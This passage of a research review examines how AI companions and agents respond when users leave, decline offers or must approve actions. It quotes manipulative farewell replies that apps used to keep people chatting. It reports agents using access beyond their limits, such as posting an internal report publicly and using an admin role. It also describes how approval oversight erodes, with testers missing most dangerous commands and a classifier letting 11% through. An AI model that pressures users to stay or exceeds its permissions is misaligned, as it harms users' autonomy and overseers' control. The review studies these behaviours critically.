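The coefficient β₁, converted back from logarithms, is the number of messages remaining after a coded message divided by the number remaining after an uncoded one at the same relative point in the conversation. This ratio was more than two for messages expressing romantic interest, whether they came from the user or the chatbot. Conversations also ran more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

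The equation accounts for position as the fraction f of the conversation that has passed. In a conversation of L messages, (1 − f) × L remain, so at any given f, more messages can remain only if the whole conversation is longer. The equation therefore can't measure how well declarations of love keep people talking.

Suppose a chatbot declares its love at message 100 of a 200-message conversation, and in another conversation it explains a tax form at message 10 of 20. Both messages are at the halfway point, so the equation compares them directly. The declaration is followed by 100 more messages and the tax explanation by 10, but that tenfold difference is just the difference in total length, and the first conversation was already long before the declaration. The regression therefore shows little more than that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations.

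Several things could explain why conversations are longer when the chatbot declares romantic interest. The declarations may keep people talking. People who are already attached to a chatbot may also talk to it for longer and draw more affection from it. The logs offer some support for this second explanation. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages, so at least some of its declarations were responses. A long conversation also gives romance more time to develop, whatever kept it going.

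Moore and colleagues adjusted their margins of error because each person contributed many messages, but they did not control for differences between users. If one person has long romantic conversations and another has short practical ones, that difference still affects the result. A better analysis would compare conversations by the same user that had already reached the same number of messages. Even then, a user's mood on a given day could affect both the topic and the length. Only an experiment that varies what the chatbot writes can separate these explanations.

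The end of a conversation in the logs also does not necessarily mean that the user stopped. A ChatGPT user can continue in a new thread, and one participant repeatedly pasted a message into new conversations to bring back the chatbot's personality. None of the 28 codes records what the chatbot did when a user said goodbye.

Moore and colleagues write that their results are correlations, and that romance and talk of sentience "could promote or result from user over-engagement". In their conclusion, however, they state that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, a causal claim that their analysis cannot support.

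### Where the pleas come from

De Freitas and colleagues describe the origin of these behaviours as an open question. Companies may have asked for them in a system prompt, or training may have rewarded them. They may also come from characters that users write, or the models may be imitating how people say goodbye in their training text. These explanations can overlap, and none fits the evidence perfectly.

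Companies have a motive to keep users from leaving. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements at the time of the audit, and every app except Flourish sold premium features. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that if an app has the incentive, "the app will be the one that decides". But this incentive does not explain how the apps rank. Chai carried advertisements, and its developers have described selecting replies with a reward model trained to prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Either pleading with users who try to leave is not a particularly good way to prolong conversations, or Chai differs from PolyBuzz in some other way.

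One possible explanation for replies that pressure users to stay is the way the characters were written. PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters, and Character.ai describes its own as user-created. A reply such as "Grabs you by the arm" reads like a stage direction, and whoever created a possessive boyfriend character may have intended it. The suicide threat that Chen and Hiniker report fits this explanation well, since the character came from a book about a disturbed man.

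But user-written characters can't fully explain the manipulative replies, because Replika offers a single companion of its own and still produced them in response to 31% of goodbyes. Platforms are also still responsible when users write the characters, because they choose which ones to display, and the audit drew on popular characters that the apps displayed. A company that ranks characters by usage may promote clingy ones unintentionally.

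Imitation is the explanation that requires the least planning. People do say "leaving already?" to friends, and characters in romantic fiction beg each other to stay. A model that has learned from such text is likely to produce some of these lines when playing a devoted partner. Imitation also fits the cases of the six people in Chen and Hiniker's study whose partner was a general assistant. But it predicts pleading wherever there is a loving character, and doesn't explain why the rate at Talkie is four times the rate at Chai.

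Flourish, an app built on a language model, gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, so imitation does not make such replies inevitable. De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for the view that the designers' intentions matter. But Flourish differs from the other apps in nearly every way. It has no advertisements or paid extras, it is about well-being, and its companion is a "wellness buddy" rather than a lover. A wellness buddy has little reason to cling, so the role alone might explain the result even if nobody at the company thought about goodbyes.

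The method may also explain part of the difference between apps. The researchers used an API only for Flourish and Chai, the two apps with the lowest rates, and the API may give access to plainer characters or a different model from the one in the app. Repeating some of the conversations by hand in the apps would test this.

The companies could settle much of this by reading their own system prompts and running the same goodbyes with the character description removed. Outsiders could run a weaker test by writing a friendly, unremarkable character on PolyBuzz or Character.ai, saying goodbye to it 200 times, and comparing the results with those from the popular characters. If the plain character pleaded as often, the cause would be the model or the company's instructions. If it hardly ever pleaded, the main cause would be the popular characters, along with whatever brings them to the top of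 the screen.

The remedy would depend on where the pleas come from. A company that has asked for them can delete the instruction, but if they come from the characters or from imitation, somebody has to add a rule that overrides the role when a user tries to leave. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully and that companies build in safeguards against threats of suicide. A platform could do both and still let users write jealous boyfriend characters, provided those characters accept it when users leave.

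## Experiments on users who have said goodbye

The audit counted pleas to stay but couldn't show whether they work. De Freitas and colleagues tested that in three online experiments, Studies 2 to 4, in May and June 2025. In Study 2 they compared different replies to a goodbye, in Study 3 they varied the length of the chat before it, and in Study 4 they asked people what they would think of a company whose app replied in these ways.

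### Six replies to a goodbye

Study 2 had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A pop-up then told participants that their required time was over and asked them to send one of three farewells, such as "I'm going to head off now". The researchers had randomly assigned them to six groups, which determined Jessie's reply. One group got a plain farewell, and each of the other five got a reply from the audit that represented one manipulative tactic. Participants could then end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

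| Reply | Wording | Further seconds | Further messages | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Curiosity hook (fear of missing out) | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
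| Pressure to respond | Asks "You're just going to leave?" and complains of not having had an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain farewell on every measure, and chance is very unlikely to explain the differences. The hook had the largest effect, adding about 82 seconds and 3.4 messages.

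The paper's main claim is that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14x". In the table, the ratio of messages sent after a manipulative farewell to those sent after a plain one is nearly 16 (3.60 to 0.23). The paper also reports that users wrote six times more words and stayed in the chat five times longer, where the ratios are 7.0 and 6.1. Each reported figure is the ratio minus one, rounded down, so the figures probably describe the increase over the plain farewell. The Harvard Gazette wrote that engagement sometimes increased "up to 14-fold", which most readers would take to be the ratio itself.

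Both numbers are large mainly because hardly anyone writes again after a plain farewell. Sampling error in the 0.23 alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 11 to 30. The difference of 3.4 messages is a more reliable measure of the effect's size. The headline number also applies only to the hook. Emotional neglect quadrupled the number of messages, but they still averaged less than one per person.

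People who got the hook wrote about five words per message, compared with roughly ten in every other group. Many of them were asking what the "one more thing" was, which fits the shorter messages.

### What people wrote after the goodbye

Two authors read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after a manipulative reply, 50 for each type of reply. In 75.4% of those they coded, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. They coded 42.8% as polite, 30.5% as continuing out of curiosity and 14.8% as negative, and a conversation could be in more than one category. Because they took the same number from each group, these percentages don't describe everyone who wrote again.

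Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people who were trying to leave. A second goodbye counts as a message, and so does "You can't stop me". After the premature-exit and neglect replies, people sent an average of less than one further message, so a repeated goodbye may account for most of the effect. A company that counted only messages would record all of these as product use.

Users responded very differently to the replies. Everyone in the hook sample showed curiosity, and only 4.1% reacted negatively. About a third objected to the restraint reply, and one of them asked whether it was a threat. One person who read that the chatbot was holding their arm offered to talk again after eight in the evening. A fifth objected to the emotional neglect reply, while more than half responded politely.

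De Freitas and colleagues attribute this politeness to the norms of human conversation, which fits Schegloff and Sacks's account of how conversations close. A chatbot that pleads with the user to stay hasn't returned their goodbye, so a user who replies "You take care of yourself too" may be trying to end the conversation properly.

GPT-4 kept generating replies after the scripted one, and in at least one conversation the pleading continued. The counts therefore reflect both the scripted reply and the replies that followed, so a user who wrote four messages may have been answering several separate attempts to keep them from leaving.

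### Curiosity and anger

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them afterwards how they had felt on reading the reply. Participants rated their curiosity, anger and guilt, and how enjoyable they had expected it to be to continue, on 100-point scales. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In its simplest form it uses two equations:

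feeling = constant + a × (1 if manipulative reply, 0 if plain) + error

messages = constant + b × feeling + c × (1 if manipulative reply, 0 if plain) + error

The coefficient a is how much the reply changes the feeling, and b is how many more messages people send for each extra point of the feeling. The product a × b is the part of the reply's effect that comes from changing the feeling, and c is the rest of the effect. The actual models included all four feelings at once.

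Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger explained part of the effect of all five manipulative replies on messages and words but not on time, which suggests that users protested in short bursts. Emotional neglect also had a negative indirect effect through curiosity, which partly offset the increase it caused. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

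Study 3 repeated the test of the hook with 1,160 people, who chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The hook again increased time, messages and words, and the length of the chat made no detectable difference. Enjoyment ratings were between 56 and 58 in all four groups, but the hook raised curiosity by 15 points after the long chat and 18 after the short one.

These results support the claim that greater enjoyment was not why people stayed, but they are weaker evidence that curiosity was the main reason. In Study 3, the hook's effect through curiosity was 6 or 7 seconds and about 0.3 messages. The test statistics suggest that its total effect was about as large as in Study 2, where it added 82 seconds and 3.4 messages. If so, the curiosity ratings account for less than a tenth of the total effect.

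The ratings may be a poor measure, because participants gave them only after the conversation had ended. Someone who had already heard the "one more thing" had to remember how curious they had been before hearing it. The same problem affects anger. Because the researchers could randomise only the replies and not the participants' feelings, an argument with the chatbot could have caused the anger that is supposed to explain it.

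Politeness could also explain some of the rest, but it was not among the feelings that participants rated. "Sure what is it?" looks like curiosity, and the coders treated it as such, but a polite person would also say it to anyone who announces one more thing to say.

The result for guilt probably depends on the setting. De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Chen and Hiniker interviewed people in long relationships with a companion, and these people did feel obliged to look after it. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it or was only using him. She swore that she meant it, but "he just wouldn't believe me". Study 3 can't show whether guilt grows with attachment, because it tested only the curiosity hook and its long chat lasted 15 minutes.

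### Which replies put people off

A company also has to consider whether a reply that keeps users in a conversation will make them leave the app later. In Study 4, 1,137 people imagined using a fictional company's app and read a user's goodbye followed by one of the six replies. They then rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and whether the company deserved to be sued.

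| Reply | Would stop using it | Would criticise it | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.6 | 35.5 | 16.6 |
| Curiosity hook | 43.0 | 35.6 | 17.2 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 | 16.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 | 20.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 | 31.0 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 | 37.4 |

The coercive and needy replies did badly on every measure. The hook did about as well as the neutral reply, and given the sample size, it is unlikely to have raised the intention to quit by more than about four points. On a separate question about whether the company should be liable for harm, the premature-exit reply scored 65.8 and the neutral one 58.0, although the paper's discussion describes the premature-exit reply as no riskier than neutral on any outcome. With 20 comparisons in the study, one difference of that size could easily be chance.

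Together with Study 2, this makes the hook commercially attractive. It added about two and a half times as many messages as restraint did, without the damage to the company's reputation. A team that ran an A/B test and picked the reply that produced the most messages would choose the hook, and would find no reason to reconsider if it checked complaints.

Luguri and Strahilevitz's results with subscription offers suggested that a company must choose between effectiveness and goodwill. But when users said goodbye to the chatbot Jessie, the mildest wording was also the most effective. The two results are compatible because the aggressive subscription screens worked by wearing people down over several steps, while Jessie's users could leave after any message.

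De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting that they're being manipulated" by the hook. Study 4 partly contradicts this, since participants rated all five replies, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral one. They seem to have noticed some manipulation but not held it against the company. Noticing it may still offer some protection, because De Freitas and colleagues report in the abstract for an April 2026 talk that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive a manipulative intent.

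Study 4 may make the hook look better than it is, for two reasons. Its neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", was colder than the farewell in Study 2, so the hook may have seemed friendly by comparison. Participants also never found out what the "one more thing" was. Real users do, and if it turns out to be nothing much every evening for a month, they may well become more annoyed than these ratings suggest.

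Some participants in Study 2 were annoyed. One posted a screenshot on a Reddit forum for the recruitment platform, and others called their chatbot clingy or possessive. One compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. These posts prompted Study 4. It recruited from the same platform three weeks after Study 2, so a few of its participants may have read them.

### What the experiments can't separate

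Random assignment makes the comparison between replies in Study 2 fairly reliable. The size of the effect outside the experiment is much less certain, because the participants had not decided to leave. They said goodbye when prompted by a pop-up, and the instructions allowed them to keep chatting for as long as they wanted.

The participants were also paid $3 for the session and had done all that was required, so some may have been keen to move on to another paid task. Others may have stayed because they thought the researchers wanted to see more conversation. Money could not have been a reason to stay, because the researchers paid a bonus of 17 cents for each extra minute but did not mention it beforehand. It is unclear whether someone who needs to catch a train or go to sleep would be easier or harder to keep in the conversation.

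Leaving also took more effort than closing a window. Participants had to click "End Conversation" and then respond to a pop-up that read "Are you sure you want to end the conversation with Jessie?", with the option to continue listed first. This is the kind of friction the experiment was designed to study. Everyone faced it, including those who got the plain farewell, so it can't explain the differences between the groups. But it added a few seconds to everyone's time and gave undecided participants another chance to stay.

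The most serious problem is that the manipulative replies differ from the control in two ways. They are manipulative, and they all leave something open, whether a question, an accusation or a promised remark. The control is a plain farewell that returns the goodbye, wishes the user a peaceful day and leaves nothing to answer. Study 2 had no group that got an ordinary question, such as "Bye! Any plans for tonight?"

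If such a question had produced one further message on average, the premature-exit and neglect replies, at 0.98 and 0.93, would have added nothing beyond the effect of being asked something. The hook would still stand out at 3.60. But a question most people wouldn't call manipulative, such as "before you go, could you tell me whether this helped?", might have done nearly as well.

Two more groups would separate these explanations. One would get a neutral question, and the other would get the extra remark at once, as in "Before you go, remember that it's going to rain". If people stayed when the remark was withheld but not when they got it at once, the withholding would be the reason they stayed.

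Each tactic was also tested with only one sentence. "I exist solely for you" may be an unusually irritating way to express need, and the audit's other example of a hook, an offer to show a selfie, might arouse more suspicion than "one more thing". Until someone tests several versions of each tactic, the table ranks only the five sentences used.

### Replications and longer trials

Study 3, by the same team and using only the hook, seems to be the only direct replication published so far. An older laboratory experiment, *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), supports the same conclusion. In it, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of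 them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off waited an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. Some who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to go against its will, and one was curious whether it would keep interacting.

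The robot had been chatty with some people and businesslike with others. Horstmann and colleagues found no clear sign that this changed how many left it on after a plea, though with so few people they could have missed a moderate difference. Those who did switch it off after a plea took 14.4 seconds on average if it had been businesslike and 6.2 seconds if it had been chatty, perhaps because an emotional plea clashed with the businesslike robot's earlier manner. The robot that didn't plead stayed silent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pleading from the effect of speaking. The default also differs from a chat's. The robot stays on if the person does nothing, so someone who hesitated for long enough had in effect agreed to its request.

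None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session. The closest longer trial is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to increase or decrease relationship-seeking behavior, such as showing emotion and talking about itself.

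At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, while the most intense version put people off, much like the needy replies in Study 2, which also did poorly.

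At the end of the month, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Study 2 required everyone to say goodbye, so it included many people who would ordinarily have left without doing so. These people may respond to a plea differently than people who choose to say goodbye.

Kirk and colleagues found that people can want more of a chatbot they like less. Their trial can't show whether pleas to stay change how much people use a chatbot, because it fixed the schedule and length of the sessions and did not vary how the chatbot answered a farewell.

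*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use (2025)* compared a companion chatbot with word games as a daily task and measured whether people kept using them after the study. Four weeks later, 65 people in each group answered a survey. In the chatbot group, 14 had kept using the chatbot for at least a few days and 6 were still using it. In the games group, 40 had kept playing for at least a few days and 26 were still playing. Being a companion evidently isn't enough to make a chatbot habit-forming, but the study did not test farewell replies.

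A company could test whether the hook keeps people using the app over time by randomly giving some users the hook and others a plain farewell for two or three months, then comparing how many in each group were still using the app at the end. It would also need to count how often users in each group said goodbye. People who learn that a farewell brings "one more thing" may start closing the window without saying goodbye, and a measure of what happens after a goodbye would miss them.

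## Saying no: declined offers, refused requests and agent approvals

When a user declines a suggestion or an assistant refuses a request, less stops than when someone ends the conversation, because the two can still go on to something else. The asymmetry is that saying no can take more effort or explanation than saying yes, or be more awkward. The difference is usually small in a chat. It is larger with task agents that ask for permission, because the user can approve an action with one key but may have to work out what the agent should do instead if they refuse.

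### When the user turns down an offer

A shop assistant who hears "no thanks" might ask once more, but probably not five times, because asking again uses time that could go to another customer and the shopper's expression makes it awkward. Neither of these restrains a chatbot. However, a chatbot user can ignore the question and type something else, while a shopper has to find a polite way out. Each repeated offer is therefore easier to decline when it comes from a chatbot, but there is less to stop the chatbot from repeating it.

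*Having Lunch Now* (2025), a user study of a planning agent called PITCH, gives examples of both repeating and rephrasing. When one participant answered a question by disclosing distress, PITCH asked it again and mentioned the tasks planned that morning. In another conversation, it repeated its proposal to set aside distraction-free time, but for later, "when you're feeling better". The researchers had built each conversation around an explicit goal, partly because earlier work suggested that varying the goals helps people stick with a programme. PITCH was their own prototype, so a company's wish for more usage doesn't explain why it kept asking.

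A model can also repeat a rejected suggestion when there is no user to persuade. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) tested models that search a catalogue for the best option over many rounds, and found that they proposed candidates already rejected in earlier rounds. Telling the models not to do this reduced the repeats substantially, and just stating that a candidate had been rejected achieved most of that reduction. The paper also cites findings that prohibitions weaken over long conversations and that software that condenses earlier text can erase them. An assistant that repeats an offer twenty messages after the user declined it may therefore have lost track of the refusal.

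How developers store a refusal can prevent some of this. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. Some use program code to limit when the agent may approach the user, while others rely only on an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow. The companions more often added a user's refusals to their records of the relationship. The model can then mention a refusal, but this doesn't necessarily stop it from approaching the user again. The researchers did not run the systems, so they can't say how often any of them ignored a refusal.

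The best measurements of persistence come from conversations about suicidal thoughts, where asking again may be right. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a user told one of 17 chatbots about suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line or a trusted person, the user declined, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help, nearly always in their first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten.

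Persistence did not make the recommendations much more useful. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. Chatbots that gave up sooner tended to present themselves as the user's support instead (the rank correlation between persistence and this behavior was −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies to a refusal. Claude Opus 5 told one user, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", though it also asked about the user's safety.

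In these conversations, the user declined an offer that would have taken them out of the chat, and the chatbot replaced it with an offer to keep talking. An auditor who counted only repeated offers would give a better score to a chatbot that dropped the first offer than to one that repeated it. However, the script made this result more likely, because one of its refusals was "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", which an offer to keep talking directly answers. A plain "no thanks" would be a fairer test. Nepal and colleagues also found that the newer version persisted less in all five pairs of models they could compare, but they can't tell why from their data.

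Luguri and Strahilevitz's subscription screens, which kept asking people who had declined, suggest that repeating an offer would make some chat users give in. An experiment could test this by having an assistant make the same offer once, twice or three times and counting how many people accept.

### When the assistant turns down a request

An assistant can decline in several ways. Suppose someone asks how to recover deleted messages from a phone, which might be their own or their partner's. The assistant can refuse flatly, saying only that it can't help, or give a reason, such as the risk of exposing private messages. It can redirect the person to something related, such as advice on backups. Or it can give partial help, explaining in general terms how phones store deleted data but leaving out the recovery steps.

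In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) included this question in an experiment where 480 people rated full answers and all four kinds of refusal. The instructions gave participants a harmless motive for some questions and a harmful one for others. People preferred a full answer whatever the motive, and rated flat refusals worst. Partial help lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave reasons or redirected the person fell in between.

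The partial answers were deliberately vague, with no statement that anything was missing, so some of their good ratings may come from people who didn't notice that the assistant had refused. In a real conversation, those people might keep asking for the missing details, whereas a clear refusal would have led them to look elsewhere. The experiment couldn't detect this because each exchange ended after one reply.

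People also dislike it when an assistant declines to answer because it doesn't know. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions with AI replies. Some replies were correct and some false, and in four of the five groups, two or four were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, then the false ones, and least with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones.

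Giving a reason for refusing, such as having found conflicting information, helped only when refusals were rare. It raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions came from a standard test set, so participants had no personal need for the answers and lost nothing by accepting a false one. People who need a correct answer, for example to file a tax return, might appreciate an honest "I don't know" more.

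A redirection can also miss what the person wanted. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, one user described being advised to see a doctor after talking about how alcohol affects people as they age. A clinician, discussing a scenario in which a model refuses to say where to find meth, said that in her own practice she would ask, "what are you seeking from this?" The person might, for example, have a landlord who accepts the drug in place of rent. Her question would lengthen the conversation, but for the user's benefit.

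### Safe completions

OpenAI changed how it trains models to refuse with GPT-5, in August 2025. Under the earlier method, the model learned to judge the request and then either answer it or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that judges the reply instead. One reward model scores how well the reply keeps to the safety policy (s), and another scores how helpful it is (h). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

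r = h × s

A clearly dangerous answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Suppose a flat refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests safe alternatives has a helpfulness of 0.6. Both are perfectly safe, so they earn 0.1 and 0.6. The formula therefore rewards the model for making its refusals more helpful.

In a controlled comparison, human reviewers found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. They judged similar shares of replies safe, 90% for the new model and 87% for the refusal-trained one. GPT-5 beat an older model, o3, by 56% to 32%. Yuan and colleagues also report gains under automatic grading, but the human comparison is better evidence because their grading scale gives flat refusals the lowest helpfulness score by definition.

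In their sample refusal, the user had asked for the specifications of a circuit for igniting pyrotechnics. GPT-5 declined but gave information the user could use immediately, naming the relevant safety standards and the datasheets to request. It then offered, under the words "I can still help safely by", to draft a checklist for vendors or provide a circuit template. These are trailing offers, because the user has to write again to get them.

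Li, Wang and colleagues counted these two additions separately in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026). They sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and used another model to classify the refusals. About 55% of the refusals offered other help or a change of topic, and 39% supplied an alternative. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 16% and 55% made an offer without supplying an alternative. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while the later GPT-5.3 more often redirected the user and also more often criticised the request.

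### Do users' ratings keep the conversation open?

A widespread dislike of refusals could affect what models learn from people's ratings. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Refusing on ethical grounds cut a reply's win rate from 36% to 8%.

Kireyev studied what users do after a refusal. Because a model's output is partly random, the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared such conversations to estimate the effect of the refusal itself. In seven of the thirteen sets of conversations large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again. The other six showed no clear effect.

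Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. Comparing similar requests reduced the gap to 3 points, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early anyway. When users of GPT-3.5-turbo did write again after a refusal, 78% of their non-empty messages repeated or escalated the request.

A provider that wants longer conversations therefore has a reason to avoid flat refusals, at least for some models. But a user who leaves after a refusal may have understood that the assistant won't help, which is what a clear refusal is meant to convey. The logs don't show which users left for that reason and which left annoyed. They also come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the effect on ordinary users may be larger or smaller.

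Some evidence suggests that training does not directly reflect users' preferences. Zheng and colleagues used five publicly available reward models and GPT-4o to score the same styles of refusal. Partial help, which people liked best of the four, often ranked last, and several models scored flat refusals highest when the motive was harmful. Companies' own reward models may differ.

Developers can also correct for users' annoyance at refusals. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on users' reactions in real conversations and includes a step that separates justified refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless ones. It also counts "That's all I need" as clear satisfaction, so a reply that ends the conversation can be rewarded.

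The simplest explanation for why models offer alternatives when they refuse is that the alternatives help users. Someone planning a fireworks display gets more from the names of the right safety standards than from "I can't help with that". The reviewers who preferred safe completions were judging helpfulness, and the reward formula does not include the number of messages. This evidence suggests that ratings push models to include more useful information in refusals, and that longer conversations are at most a side effect.

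That defence is weaker when a refusal offers an alternative without providing it. A rater may count a promised checklist as help even though the user doesn't have it yet. Developers could test this by asking raters to compare refusals that include the alternative with refusals that only offer it. If the offers scored nearly as well, training on such ratings would encourage models to hold help back until the next message.

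### When an agent asks for approval

A task agent may stop and wait for the user's approval before it runs a command or edits a file. The user can approve by pressing one key. To refuse sensibly, they have to read the command or edit, see what is wrong with it and often explain what to do instead, while the work is paused.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them, and a plan contains more to disagree with. But part of the difference is probably because sending back a plan interrupts less work than stopping a half-finished job.

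A better test of attention is whether people catch a bad command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many similar ones.

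Fatigue can't be the main reason for the failures, though, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They knew they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless from the start. People who click quickly also reach 50 requests sooner, so some of the decline may reflect differences between testers.

Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

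These figures are also a reason to doubt the suggestion that regular pauses would end unwanted runs the way replaced payment cards end subscriptions. A customer with a new card has to find it and type in the number, and this happens only every few years. If an agent pauses every few minutes and one key restarts it, people will probably just press the key. A pause should work better if it is rare and shows what the run has cost so far.

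### When the agent no longer has to ask

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier model now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% still get through.

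The change also reverses the default, so that when the user does nothing, the agent continues instead of soon stopping as it would under manual approval. Unlike a chat assistant, an agent with automatic approval doesn't have to persuade anyone to continue. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer runs and presents them as a benefit, which they often are.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people handled approvals before the default changed. New users auto-approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but an agent that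 works without asking also gives its user more to interrupt in each turn, so the higher rate doesn't prove closer attention.

Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to go on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. So in the last three groups, about three in ten interruptions, users mainly objected to the agent still working. Claude assigned these reasons, and they cover only interrupted runs, so the figures exclude runs that users forgot about.

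The agent also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A question at the end of a chat answer encourages the user to continue, but a question during a long run halts the work until the user replies and gives them a chance to reconsider the whole task.

Agents sometimes add work that nobody requested. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to post the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user wanted read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked both. These look like excessive ways of finishing a task, and nothing about them suggests that Claude was trying to prolong the run.

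Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Users chose their own mode and the sample contains only flagged sessions, so the approval mode may not explain the difference. Smaller additions, such as an extra feature in a program, don't count as serious harm, but the user still has to read them and may have to make another request to remove them.

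An agent that has finished a task may also propose another. The user can decline by ignoring the proposal, because the agent has already stopped. Accepting may be too easy, since a "yes" usually leads to just one more reply in a chat but can start a long run here. In early 2026 the typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while roughly one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic's list of common reasons for stopping doesn't include proposals for further work, so we can't tell from its data how often people accept them. If each proposal came with an estimate of time and cost, users would at least know what they were agreeing to.

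## Session endings: break reminders, chats closed by the assistant, and laws on exit

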